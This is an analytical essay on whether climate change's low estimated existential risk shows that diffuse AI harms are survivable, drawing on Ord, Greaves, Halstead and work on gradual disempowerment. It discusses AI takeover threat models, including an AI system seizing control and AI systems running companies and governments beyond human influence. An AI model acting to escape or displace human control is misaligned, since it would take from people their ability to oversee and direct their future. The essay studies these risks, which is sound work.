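# Does climate change's low existential risk show that diffuse AI harms are survivable?

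## What is being compared

Climate change and artificial intelligence (AI) both appear on lists of existential risks, which are dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Most researchers who study these risks expect climate change to do great harm but think it very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe. Researchers disagree much more about AI, which some rate as the largest existential risk of the century.

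Most writing on AI risk has dealt with sudden disasters, in which a powerful system escapes human control or a malicious person uses one to do terrible harm. Some researchers worry instead that companies, governments and ordinary users could each make sensible decisions about AI that slowly add up to lasting damage nobody chose. Climate change is the natural comparison, since it also comes from the ordinary choices of billions of people. But a sceptic could reply that if humanity can survive climate change, perhaps it can survive slow harm from AI as well. Judging that reply requires a clear idea of what counts as an existential catastrophe and what makes a harm diffuse.

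### Existential catastrophe

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which means roughly everything that people and their descendants could still achieve. He excludes "new dark ages", however terrible, because humanity could recover from them. By this definition, a disaster could kill a large part of the world's population without being an existential catastrophe, as long as the survivors could eventually rebuild.

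Ord divides existential catastrophes into three kinds by their permanent outcome. The first is extinction. In the second, unrecoverable collapse, people survive but lose civilisation and can never rebuild it. In the third, unrecoverable dystopia, civilisation survives but is permanently stuck in a terrible form with little or no value.

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, argues that a definition based on extinction alone would miss outcomes that are about as bad but leave survivors. A nuclear war might leave a small population living at subsistence level for good. A totalitarian regime might use advanced technology to control the whole world permanently. Extreme climate change might permanently cut the number of people the Earth can support, so it could qualify as an existential catastrophe without killing everyone.

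A dystopia can exist without a dictator. According to an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing good effectively, Ord also divides dystopias by whether most, only some or none of the people living in them want them. An unplanned process could most easily produce the kind that nobody wants, since everyone might dislike the direction of events while no one had the power to change it.

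With AI, this third form of catastrophe would leave people alive, perhaps in comfort, but no longer in control of their future. In a podcast interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord said that humans control their own destiny in a way that blackbirds and orangutans do not, because of something broadly like intelligence. Humans could lose that control if they built something more intelligent than themselves.

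Losing control is not necessarily a catastrophe. Greaves allows that another kind of being, even an artificial one, could replace humans as the dominant species without catastrophe if its future held as much value as ours. Anyone who calls a loss of control existential therefore has to show that it would last and would waste most of the value the future could have held.

It also makes sense to read "permanent" as "very unlikely to be reversed" rather than "impossible to reverse". Greaves imagines a global dictatorship that people have about a 1% chance of overthrowing. A better future is still possible, but it would be odd to deny that the takeover was an existential catastrophe. This weaker condition is easier for a slow process to meet.

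In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord dated a catastrophe to the moment when humanity loses its potential, which may come long before anyone dies. For an asteroid, that could be the last day on which a deflection programme would still have worked. For climate change, it would be the point after which no response could prevent a later extinction or collapse, even if the worst effects were centuries away.

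A gradual process can also have a decisive moment, because it can pass the point of no return without anything dramatic happening or anyone noticing. This helps with a difficulty raised in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024), which quotes Ord as treating a catastrophe as "a single decisive event" and presents this as typical of a field focused mainly on sudden disasters.

### Diffuse harm

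When governments began writing AI strategies in the late 2010s, analysts usually sorted the dangers into misuse and accidents. Misuse means someone uses AI to do wrong, for example by faking a video for political ends or building a drone that finds its own target. In an accident, a system behaves in a way its makers did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits someone.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that these two categories leave out a third source of harm, structure, by which they meant the situation in which people act, including their incentives and their rivals. A technology can make that situation worse even when it works as intended and nobody abuses it. Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Because the timetables interlocked, governments had to mobilise their armies quickly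 and completely or not at all. On one prominent account, this helped cause a war that many of them entered for defensive reasons, though historians still dispute how much the railways mattered.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe also distinguish structural causes from misuse and accidents by asking what would happen if one person or organisation behaved differently. If a criminal gave up a planned attack, or an engineer took more care, the chance of harm from misuse or accident might fall a good deal. If the cause is structural, the risk would stay about the same, because somebody else in the same position would probably do what the first would have done. They compare this with an avalanche, where asking how the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the slide.

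An apparent accident can have structural causes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of a self-driving car operated by Uber that killed someone in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that it had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad next to its competitors. They also felt under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. More careful engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

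Diffuse harm is a narrower idea than structural risk. It builds up from many actors' ordinary choices, so changing any one actor's choices would barely reduce it. Some structural risks are not diffuse. For example, AI could make it easier to track submarines carrying nuclear missiles, and in a crisis a government might feel it had to strike before it lost its own weapons. That danger would come from a handful of governments' decisions, and the damage would happen all at once. In other examples from Zwetsloot and Dafoe, which are closer to diffuse harm, many employers replace workers with software because it has become cheaper, or many firms collect more personal data because they can now make money from it.

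Climate change fits the definition well. Zwetsloot and Dafoe list it with segregation and war as bad outcomes that can happen without anyone necessarily wanting or intending them. Ord contrasts it with nuclear weapons, which a few powerful actors control, whereas climate change combines the small effects of everyone's choices. If one household stopped burning fossil fuels tomorrow, the temperature in 2100 would be practically the same.

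Petroleum shows how many kinds of diffuse harm can come from one useful product. Burning it contributes to rising seas and dirty city air. Plastics made from it break down into microplastics, and money from selling it has sustained belligerent governments. No single driver, oil company or state is to blame for all of this. Petroleum may even have done humanity more good than harm, which is part of the difficulty, because almost everyone who adds to the damage also benefits.

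Two recent accounts of AI risk describe diffuse harm that ends in an existential catastrophe. One is gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them in those areas. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen without any coordinated attempt to seize power. They would count a permanent loss of influence as existential even if living standards held up, because humanity could no longer direct resources towards its own goals.

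Kasirzadeh uses the term "accumulative risk" for the risk that many smaller AI harms weaken society until some shock causes a collapse it cannot recover from. Kasirzadeh compares these harms to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together may change the climate irreversibly.

The two accounts describe different catastrophes. Accumulative risk ends in collapse. Gradual disempowerment could leave a rich and orderly world that people no longer run, although Kulveit and colleagues think it could also end in extinction. A reason to expect society to hold together under strain would therefore count against the first account but might not weaken the second.

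### The two estimates

Ord also put numbers on the main existential risks. These are his best guesses, from 2020, of the chance that each one causes an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years:

| Risk | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Natural pandemic | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
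| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| All existential risks together | 1 in 6 |

"Unaligned" AI is AI whose goals do not match human interests. In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord broke the figure for unaligned AI into about a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century and about a 20% chance that humanity then fails to stay in charge of its future. Multiplying the two gives 10%, a hundred times the figure for climate change.

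Ord acknowledges that these are personal judgements. He says they show the right order of magnitude, but that each could easily be three times too high or too low. If the climate figure were three times too low and the AI figure three times too high, AI would still be about eleven times as risky as climate change. But the true uncertainty may be wider. The commentary *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* describes even a factor of three as surprisingly precise. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that there is little hard evidence about unprecedented events, and that a more sceptical reader could put the total risk at one in 1,000 instead of Ord's one in six.

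The estimates also allow for people's efforts to protect themselves. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he would put the total risk at about one in three if humanity kept mostly ignoring these dangers. He halves that figure because he expects people to take the threats more seriously as they become harder to ignore. So a low estimate for a particular risk does not mean that the risk would stay low if people did nothing about it.

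Ord's figure of one in 1,000 covers only outcomes from which humanity would never recover, so it does not mean that the harm from climate change will be mild. He regards some level of catastrophe as certain and is mainly unsure how bad it will get.

Ord returned to his estimates in *The Precipice Revisited* in February 2024. He thought climate risk had gone down, partly because the worst emissions projections now looked unlikely. For AI risk, he saw many changes but no clear direction. He gave no new figures and said that none of the old ones had changed much.

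Ord's one in ten for AI mostly reflects the fear that an AI system will seize control, so the gap between the two figures is not a comparison of two diffuse harms. He expected new technologies such as AI to resemble nuclear weapons more than climate change, with sudden breakthroughs and a small number of actors. He gives no separate figure for diffuse harm from AI. Climate change is the best-known diffuse harm that does have an estimate, so readers may be inclined to use that estimate instead.

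The question is whether the low existential risk from climate change is a good reason to believe that diffuse harms from AI are survivable. Harms are survivable in this sense if they are very unlikely to cause extinction, unrecoverable collapse or a permanent loss of control over the future. They could still do great damage.

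## State the argument exactly

The climate inference is the argument that, since climate change is very unlikely to be existential, diffuse AI harms are survivable. A sceptic who offers it could mean that slow, unintended harms can never end in an existential catastrophe, or only that they rarely do. The sceptic might just want people to stop using climate change as an example, or might be relying on a general belief that people deal with problems they can see coming. Each of these positions needs different evidence, and a good objection to one may not apply to another.

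### The deductive version

The most ambitious version would rule out the danger completely:

1. No diffuse harm can cause an existential catastrophe.
2. The AI harms in question are diffuse.
3. Therefore these AI harms cannot cause an existential catastrophe.

The conclusion follows from the premises. If both premises were true, we would know, without studying AI any further, that neither gradual disempowerment nor accumulative risk could end in an existential catastrophe. The sceptic needs climate change only to support the first premise, and it is poor support for a claim about every diffuse harm.

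Aristotle described arguments of this form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives his example. The Thebans suffered from a war against their neighbours, the Phocians, so wars between neighbours are bad, so Athens should not fight its neighbour Thebes. The last step is valid, but the rule that wars between neighbours are bad is based on a single war. Similarly, one harm that humanity will probably survive is weak evidence that humanity would survive every harm of that kind.

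Climate change does not fit the rule that diffuse harms cannot cause an existential catastrophe. Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 is low, but anyone who puts the chance above zero accepts that a diffuse harm could cause one. The sceptic could instead claim that diffuse harms very rarely do so, but then the conclusion would be only probable and the argument would no longer be deductive.

### Whether a slow process can be a decisive event

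The sceptic could also defend the first premise by definition, without mentioning climate change. In the remark Kasirzadeh quotes, Ord contrasts a "single decisive event" with "any combination of events that is bad in sum". Diffuse harm seems to be such a combination, since it consists of many small effects. On this reading, it could not be an existential catastrophe, however bad it became.

But "decisive" can also mean that something settles the future, whether or not it happens suddenly. Ord goes on to call an existential catastrophe "the point where we failed", which fits the way he dates a climate catastrophe to the point of no return.

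Ord would count even permanently locking in the present state of civilisation as an existential catastrophe if humanity could achieve far more than it has so far. In a passage quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, he compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child. The child does not suffer at first, but the choice may ruin the rest of their life.

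Some slow processes may not have a decisive moment at all. Suppose people lose a little influence over their future every year, and each loss makes the next one slightly harder to reverse. There may be no particular year in which recovery became unlikely. One of the definitions that Greaves considers can handle this, because it compares the beginning and end of a period instead of looking for an event. It uses expected value, which is the average value of all the possible futures, weighted by how likely each one is. An existential catastrophe happens during the period if

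V₁ − V₂ > α(V₁ − X)

Here V₁ is the expected value of the future at the start of the period, and V₂ is the expected value at the end. X is what the expected value would be if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly, so V₁ − X is the expected value that such an extinction would destroy. The fraction α is the share of V₁ − X that must be lost for the loss to count as existential. Greaves thinks either 50% or 90% would be reasonable.

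Suppose V₁ is 100, X is zero and α is 50%, and the future loses two points of expected value every year. No single year's loss is close to the threshold, but after 26 years the total loss is 52 points, so an existential catastrophe has happened. The definition uses actual chances rather than people's beliefs about them, so the loss counts even if nobody notices it.

Greaves leans towards a different definition, based on how much a particular event would reduce expected value. She also thinks it natural not to count everything as an event. Humanity never settling another planet, for example, would be more of a non-event. Humanity would lose just as much from a slow loss of influence even if a sceptic called that a non-event too, so the dispute would only be about the label.

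The sceptic can still conclude from Ord's remark that harms do not become existential just because there are many of them. If AI put millions of people out of work and filled the news with lies, the combined damage could be terrible and still leave humanity able to recover. Someone who thinks the damage would be existential has to explain what would prevent recovery.

### The inductive version

A more modest sceptic would use climate change as evidence about similar cases:

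1. Climate change is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe.
2. Climate change and diffuse AI harms belong to the same reference class, meaning the set of cases from which people estimate the chance for a new case.
3. If one member of a reference class has a low risk, the others are more likely to have a low risk too.
4. Therefore diffuse AI harms are less likely to be existential than they would otherwise seem.

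If this version is sound, it gives people a reason to lower their estimate of the risk from AI, but it does not show that the risk is low. How far the estimate should fall depends on how similar the two cases are and on what other evidence people have. Someone who started out very worried might end up only slightly less worried.

The second premise is the difficult one, because every case belongs to many classes. Climate change is a form of pollution and a side effect of cheap energy as well as a diffuse harm. AI is a source of diffuse harm, but it could also be grouped with cases in which a more capable group took control from a less capable one, which would suggest a much higher risk. Calling both harms diffuse does not show which class gives the better estimate.

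The inductive version also has very little data behind it. An insurer can estimate how likely a house is to burn down from the records of thousands of houses. The sceptic has one well-studied example of a diffuse harm that might be existential, climate change, and nobody yet knows how it will end. The low figure for climate change is a forecast, so the inductive version uses one uncertain judgement to correct another.

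### The undercutting version

Some sceptics may only want to take away an example that the other side has been using:

1. Some people support the claim that diffuse harms can be existential by pointing to climate change.
2. Climate change is very unlikely to be existential.
3. Therefore climate change gives little support to that claim.

Kasirzadeh, for one, likens the gradual build-up of AI risk to climate change. If the argument is sound, it removes one reason to believe that diffuse harms can be existential, but it does not show that they can't be. People who were worried about AI partly because of the climate example should go back to whatever they would have thought without it.

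How much they lose depends on what they used the example for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes analogies that make a conclusion more probable from those that only show an idea is worth investigating. Darwin compared natural selection with the way breeders select animals and plants. He thought the comparison made his hypothesis probable only "in some very slight degree", and checked whether the hypothesis could explain a large number of facts.

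Writers on AI can use climate change in the same limited way, to show that many small contributions can add up to a large change that nobody chose and that is hard to reverse. That is true even if the change never becomes existential. The sceptic's objection is much stronger against anyone who uses climate change as evidence that diffuse harms do become existential.

The undercutting version also makes it harder to use the comparison selectively. Someone who has called climate change a good model for AI risk would have to explain which parts of the comparison hold, and why, in order to reject the low climate estimate. They cannot just say that the two have nothing in common. The undercutting version does less to weaken an argument that starts from how AI could replace people in the economy and the state, because that argument does not depend on the climate example.

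### The general law

The last version relies on how people usually respond to slow disasters:

1. Whenever people can see a disaster coming slowly, they find a way to avoid it.
2. Diffuse AI harms would come slowly, and people would see them coming.
3. Therefore people will find a way to avoid them.

The first premise comes from the *Dilbert* cartoonist Scott Adams, who called it the law of slow-moving disasters. He supported it with four predicted disasters that did not happen. Thomas Malthus thought a growing population would run out of food, but farmers learned to grow more. People also expected a global nuclear war to start, the world's oil to run out and government debt to ruin the American economy. In *The Non-Expert Problem and Climate Change Science*, Adams (2016) applied the same reasoning to global warming. He put it near the bottom of his worries because he thought that, if the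 scientists were right, people would find ways to clean up the atmosphere.

If the law were true, people would avoid diffuse AI harms altogether, which is more than the sceptic needs to show. But climate change would no longer be the evidence. It would be one more case, still unfinished, to which the law applies. A sceptic who argues this way needs a good record of past disasters, and the low estimate for climate change adds little to it.

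Adams's examples are weaker than they look. Readers discussed them in replies to *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (Schubert 2016), a post about a similar idea. One pointed out that Malthus had only said what would happen if the population grew without limit, which it hasn't. The same reader doubted that the end of the Cold War counted as finding a way to avoid disaster, since there had been several close calls and the collapse of the Soviet Union surprised everyone. Another noticed that Adams had answered a worry about American debt by saying that the deficit was shrinking, although a country with a shrinking deficit is still adding to its debt.

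Readers also listed disasters that people failed to prevent. Diplomats had more than a month to stop the crisis that led to the First World War. The crew of the Titanic had over two and a half hours to fill the lifeboats and still did not fill them properly. These cases show that people can waste a warning, but they are poor tests of a law about slow disasters because they happened quickly. Overfishing and tobacco are better tests. Annual deaths from tobacco kept rising for decades after doctors had shown how deadly it was. One reader thought climate change itself was a disaster that had happened despite the warnings.

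Adams could reply that many countries did eventually cut smoking. But if any later improvement counts as avoiding a disaster, almost nothing could refute the law. Read that way, the law would also be no help with existential risk, where people have to act before the point of no return. And history is a biased sample, because nobody would have been left to record a disaster that killed everyone.

Schubert makes the more careful claim that people who predict disasters often underestimate how hard others will work to prevent them, and calls this mistake "sleepwalk bias". Marx, for example, predicted that the ruling classes would fail to prevent a bloody revolution. Another example is the year 2000 computer bug, which programmers spent years fixing beforehand.

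Schubert suggests two causes. It is easier to extend a trend than to work out how people will react to it. People also confuse predictions with warnings, which describe what will happen if nobody acts. A forecaster may prefer to predict a disaster because a prediction alarms people more than a warning does. If people then prevent the disaster, the forecast will look too pessimistic.

If Schubert is right, some estimates of existential risk may be too high. Schubert presents this as one reason to be somewhat less worried, though other reasons could outweigh it. When readers raised the First World War and similar cases, Schubert answered that people do sometimes sleepwalk into disasters, but less often than others expect. A single counterexample would refute Adams's law, but it is only weak evidence against this more modest claim. Testing the claim would require a representative sample of past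 warnings and their outcomes, which one reader thought would be hard to collect.

Schubert later listed conditions that make sleepwalking more likely. A disaster may arrive too fast, or turn out to be technically harder to prevent than people first thought. It may also be difficult to observe, as Schubert says of the 2008 financial crisis and possibly of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Climate change is the example for two other conditions, because voters may find it less pressing than their immediate concerns and each country is tempted to leave the work to others. Schubert, who named sleepwalk bias, therefore did not regard climate change as a clear case of people responding in time.

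Ord's estimates already allow for people's efforts to protect themselves, so anyone who lowers his figures further because of sleepwalk bias has to show that Ord allowed too little for those efforts. Otherwise, they may be counting the same reason for optimism twice.

Some writers expect the opposite of what Adams expects. Olson (2016) argues in *Missing the Slow Train* that people are especially bad at handling slow problems. He draws on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who thinks human brains evolved to react to threats that are intentional, immoral, imminent and instantaneous. Influenza sometimes kills more than 40,000 Americans in a year without causing much alarm, whereas a terrorist who killed a few dozen with a biological weapon would dominate the news. Climate change is like influenza in that nobody is trying to cause it.

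Olson also reports a rough guess by David Rejeski of the Wilson Center that the public and politicians tend to overlook changes slower than about 2–3% a year. Deforestation, at just under 1% a year, gets little attention, while American college tuition, which rises more than 6% a year, makes headlines. All this helps to explain why people might respond late. But Olson accepts that people can overcome these habits and often do, and he does not measure how often they fail. Neither he nor Adams gives a reliable rate at which societies avert slow disasters, so the general law cannot replace studying the particular case.

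### What "survivable" has to mean

A small change in wording can make any of these versions fail. For example, a sceptic might say that climate change will not wipe out humanity, so it is not existential, so humanity can survive harms like it. The meaning changes at each step, even though the three claims sound the same.

Inferring "not existential" from "not extinction" overlooks unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia, which are also existential. The mistake is common, and Convergence Analysis finds people who study these risks writing "existential" when they mean only extinction. The next step, to "survivable", introduces the everyday sense of the word, in which people survive something if they are alive afterwards.

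Suppose that in 2200 ten billion people are healthy and have enough to eat, but AI systems run the companies and governments, and what people want has no effect on what those systems do. Elections still take place, but the winners cannot change anything important. Humanity has survived in the everyday sense. It has also suffered an existential catastrophe if people can never regain their influence and the future is worth far less as a result.

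The people in this world might not know that the catastrophe has happened. Greaves describes a global dictatorship that uses powerful AI to make itself permanent, while a resistance movement keeps hoping to overthrow it. Only the dictators' inner circle knows that the resistance cannot win. The catastrophe happened when the dictatorship took over, even if nobody outside that circle ever finds out. People could be similarly wrong about a gradual loss of influence, and believe for generations that they could take back control whenever they wanted. This is a problem for the general law, which only covers disasters that people can see coming.

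A study that finds that warming is very unlikely to cause human extinction supports only part of the premise that climate change poses a low existential risk, because warming could still cause an unrecoverable collapse of civilization.

### How to test the analogy

The deductive version of the argument needs no analogy if its first premise is true. The other versions depend on climate change and AI being alike in some way. In an argument from analogy, two things are similar in some known respects and one has a further feature, so the other probably has it too. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued this way that there might be life on other planets, because like the Earth they go round the sun and turn on an axis, and some have moons.

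Counting similarities is a poor way to judge an argument by analogy, because many of them may be irrelevant to the conclusion. In 1966, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed stricter conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. One is that the shared features must be causally connected to the feature that the argument carries over from one case to the other. Another is that the two cases must not differ in anything essential to that connection. For example, physicists once modelled heat as a fluid, but the total quantity of a fluid stays the same as it flows, and they discovered that this is not true of heat. Hesse considered the analogy unacceptable for this reason.

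Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, has a similar test. An advocate of an analogy must first explain how the known similarities lead to the further feature in the familiar case. There must then be reason to think that the same connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference to break it. Which differences are critical depends on the explanation. For example, most AI harms do not involve carbon dioxide, but that difference undermines the climate inference only if carbon dioxide is part of what makes climate change survivable.

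Hesse also used tables to separate the similarities between two cases from the causes at work within each of them. For the climate inference, such a table might look like this:

| Feature | Climate change | Diffuse AI harms |
|---|---|---|
| Many actors contribute | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody intends the overall harm | Yes | Yes |
| Most contributors also benefit | Yes | Yes |
| Very unlikely to be existential | Yes, if the climate premise is true | Unknown |

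The first three rows make the comparison attractive, but they do not explain why humanity would survive climate change. If anything, they make climate change more dangerous, because nobody can stop it alone and most people have a reason to keep contributing to it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument about Mars that has the same problem. Scientists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that there might be simple life on Mars. Present-day Mars is very cold, so it is more like Antarctica than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago was. But cold makes life harder, so ancient Mars was probably the better place for it, even though it was less like Antarctica. Similarly, showing that AI harms are as diffuse as those of climate change would make the two look more alike without making AI any safer.

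The sceptic therefore needs a limiting condition, meaning a fact that keeps a harmful process from growing until it is existential. It might be a physical fact about how the damage builds up, or a fact about people's ability to respond. The inference from climate change to diffuse AI harms is good if both have the same limiting conditions, but weak if the AI harms lack an important one.

Hesse's causal condition may be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity, including its colour and crooked path. He suggested that pointed metal might attract lightning, as it attracted electricity, although he knew of no cause that connected this with the twelve properties. He turned out to be right. But Franklin wanted this tested, and he would have lost little if the experiment had failed. Nobody can test in that way whether a harm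 is existential, so a long list of similarities is less useful here.

The philosopher John Norton goes further and argues that no general rule can show whether an analogy is good, because that depends on particular facts about the cases. For example, Galileo could infer that there were mountains on the moon because light and shadow work the same way there as on Earth. Bartha (2020) agrees that analogies have no universal logic but still thinks general tests are useful. On either view, the sceptic has to look at the facts about climate change and AI.

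The sceptic has to establish how unlikely an existential climate catastrophe is, identify the limiting conditions that keep it unlikely, and check whether each condition also holds for AI. If one does not, that alone would not prove that diffuse AI harms are existential, because AI might have limiting conditions of its own.

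## Check the climate premise

The climate premise concerns only outcomes from which humanity would never recover. John Halstead wrote the most detailed study of those outcomes, *Climate Change Longtermism* (2023), as research for the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. He divides the problem into how much greenhouse gas people emit, how much warming that causes and how much harm the warming does.

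Halstead expected about 2.7°C of warming above pre-industrial levels by 2100 under the policies in place when he wrote. Few researchers think this much warming could end humanity by itself. They disagree more about the effects of much greater warming, and about how moderate warming might affect politics.

### How hot the planet could get

Ord first wanted to rule out a runaway greenhouse effect. Water vapour traps heat, so a warming ocean gives off vapour that warms the planet further. If this continued until the oceans evaporated, temperatures would rise by hundreds of degrees and all complex life would die. This probably happened on Venus, where the surface is now 462°C.

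In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord said he had found a good paper showing that no amount of carbon dioxide could do this to the Earth unless the sun grew brighter or the Earth moved closer to it. He thought the paper was probably right but was reluctant to rely on a single paper for something so important. Halstead puts the threshold at 3,000 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide or more. 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that published Ord's interview, says in its guide *Climate change* that burning all the fossil fuel people could ever extract would raise the level to about 2,000 ppm.

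Ord was less sure about a moist greenhouse effect, in which the oceans remain but the temperature could rise by about 40°C. Scientists think this is unlikely too, but they are less confident, and it happens in some models. Ord did not expect either effect, but could not rule them out as firmly as he had hoped.

The Earth's past is somewhat reassuring because the planet has been much hotter without losing its oceans. In the mid-Cretaceous, around 100 million years ago, it was about 20°C warmer than before industrialisation. Species did not die out any faster than usual, according to *Summary of John Halstead's Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change* (2025). But Ord found this record less helpful than he had expected. The continents were sometimes joined together, which changes how the atmosphere behaves. Temperature records from so long ago also have gaps of thousands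 of years, so they could miss a short spike.

The speed of warming may matter as well as the amount. During the Paleocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum, an ancient warm period, temperatures rose by 5°C over 3,000 to 20,000 years. Even the fastest estimate is less than 0.2°C a century, whereas the world has warmed by nearly 1°C since 1980. Past warm periods are therefore good evidence that a hot planet can support life, but weaker evidence about a planet that warms this quickly.

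Ord also looked for feedbacks that could add a lot of warming. He was most concerned about the large stores of carbon in permafrost (ground that stays frozen all year) and methane clathrate (an ice-like substance under the ocean floor that traps methane). If all the carbon in either store escaped, it could cause very severe warming. Scientists thought this unlikely, or expected it to take many centuries, but Ord knew of no strong argument that it could not happen.

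The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has since given some reasons to worry less. 80,000 Hours reports that the clathrates hold about twice as much carbon as people have emitted, but the IPCC expects any release to take centuries or millennia. Some permafrost is already melting, and at the upper end of the models it could add about 1°C in a world that human emissions had warmed by 6°C. Halstead's high estimate is only about 0.1°C.

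Ord's best-known figure, 9–13°C of warming by 2300, comes from models of what would happen if people burned all known fossil fuel reserves, about 5,000 gigatonnes (billion tonnes) of carbon. He also used it as a rough guide to warming from the clathrates, because he thought they held a similar amount of carbon. He did not expect people to burn all their fossil fuels, but he could imagine it happening if, for example, a superpower in a new cold war found it useful to emit as much as possible.

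The figure now looks too high even for that scenario, because nobody could extract so much carbon. The highest estimate of recoverable fossil fuel that 80,000 Hours found is 2,860 gigatonnes, and Halstead gives a range of 1,000 to 3,000. He thinks burning all of it would most likely cause 7°C of warming, with a 1 in 6 chance of more than 9.5°C. Warming in Ord's range is still possible, but only with both extreme emissions and bad luck.

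In one modelling study, the clouds that shade large parts of the ocean broke up once carbon dioxide reached about 1,200 or 1,300 ppm. By Halstead's account, this would add 8°C of warming within years or decades, on top of the 5°C that would already have occurred. Many scientists think the model is too simple, but there is no consensus. 80,000 Hours treats the total of 13°C as roughly the most warming that could happen before people had time to adapt.

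### Climate sensitivity

The amount of warming also depends on climate sensitivity, which is how much the temperature would eventually rise if carbon dioxide doubled from its pre-industrial level. As a rough rule, every doubling adds the same amount:

warming = S × log₂(C / C₀)

Here S is the climate sensitivity, C is the concentration of carbon dioxide and C₀ is the pre-industrial concentration, 278 ppm. The warming is S at 556 ppm, after one doubling of carbon dioxide, and 2S at 1,112 ppm, after two. Without feedbacks, S would be about 1.2°C. Feedbacks from water vapour and clouds make it higher and much harder to estimate.

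When Ord wrote *The Precipice*, the IPCC's likely range for S, the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, was 1.5–4.5°C, which had barely changed in 40 years. "Likely" meant only a two-thirds chance, so there was about a 1 in 6 chance that S was higher than 4.5°C. Ord combined this range with one or two doublings of carbon dioxide and got 1.5°C to 9°C of warming. He also warned that a policy to keep warming below 3°C usually aims to keep the median forecast below 3°C, so the world could follow the policy and still warm by 5°C.

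In 2021 the IPCC narrowed the likely range of S to 2.5–4°C and gave a 95% chance that it is below 5°C. With the new range, Ord's calculation gives 2.5–8°C. The top is only one degree lower than before, so two doublings would still be extremely dangerous. Very high values of S also now look less likely, which matters more because Ord thought much of the existential risk came from them.

Ord distinguishes this from the progress on emissions, which people achieved by acting. In 2021, scientists learned that the risk from the planet's sensitivity had always been lower than they feared.

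The simple formula is least reliable for the hottest scenarios, because cloud feedbacks can make the climate more sensitive as it warms. Some people also trust the main climate models less than Halstead does. The *Summary* links to one argument for trusting them less, which gives extreme warming a significantly higher chance. The *Summary* considers the risk fairly low whoever is right.

### What extreme warming would do

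Ord examined models of up to about 20°C of warming and still found substantial areas where people could live. Coasts would be less affected than inland areas, and high plateaus such as Tibet would not become extremely hot. The highest estimate 80,000 Hours found for sea level rise if the polar ice melted completely is about 80 metres, which would flood 50 major cities but leave the vast majority of land dry.

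A world 13°C warmer would still be horrific. People in the tropics could not work outdoors for most of the year, and one expert told 80,000 Hours that drought and failed harvests would probably kill hundreds of millions of people.

Richards and colleagues (2023) give a much higher death toll, estimating that about six billion people could starve by 2100 if the world warmed by 8–12°C or more. They assume that land use and cropland area stay the same, which probably makes the figure too high, since farmers could move to places that are now too cold. But even if they are right, roughly two billion people would survive, more than were alive in 1900.

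Survivors might still be unable to rebuild. Wiblin suggested to Ord that a world with room for only a billion people might have too few researchers and factories to keep developing. Ord replied that humanity had reached its first billion once before, and that the survivors would know about technologies their ancestors had to invent. He agreed that the worry would apply to a small enough population, such as ten people, but thought it would take a very extreme event to make even half of the Earth's surface uninhabitable.

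This reply is persuasive about population size but less so about energy. The first billion people had plenty of fossil fuel left to burn. As 80,000 Hours points out, very severe warming would probably mean that people had used up most of it, which could make it harder to recover from a collapse. So the evidence against an unrecoverable collapse is good, but weaker than the evidence against extinction.

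### Why the direct estimates differ

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he knew of no plausible way for climate change to cause extinction or an irrevocable collapse. He puts the risk at 1 in 1,000, mainly to allow for a way that nobody has thought of. Physicists built nuclear weapons in 1945, but scientists didn't recognise the danger of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks out the sun, until the early 1980s. Ord thinks scientists could also have missed some effects of a change as large and fast as current climate change.

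Halstead built several models of the risk of extinction from the direct effects of climate change, and struggled to get it above 1 in 100,000. That figure covers all of future time, whereas Ord's covers only a century, which makes the gap between them even larger than the raw numbers suggest. However, the two figures are not quite comparable, because Ord's also includes collapse and dystopia.

The philosopher David Thorstad also thinks Ord's estimate is much too high. He began his blog series "Exaggerating the risks" with climate change because there is better evidence about it than about most other existential risks. He is quite concerned about the worst climate scenarios but considers extinction very unlikely even in those. Thorstad relies heavily on Halstead's report, so his estimate and Halstead's should not count as independent.

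80,000 Hours guesses that the chance of direct extinction is even lower, at less than 1 in 1,000,000. It argues partly that scientists estimate climate sensitivity in several ways, which are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, so unknown effects should mostly cancel out.

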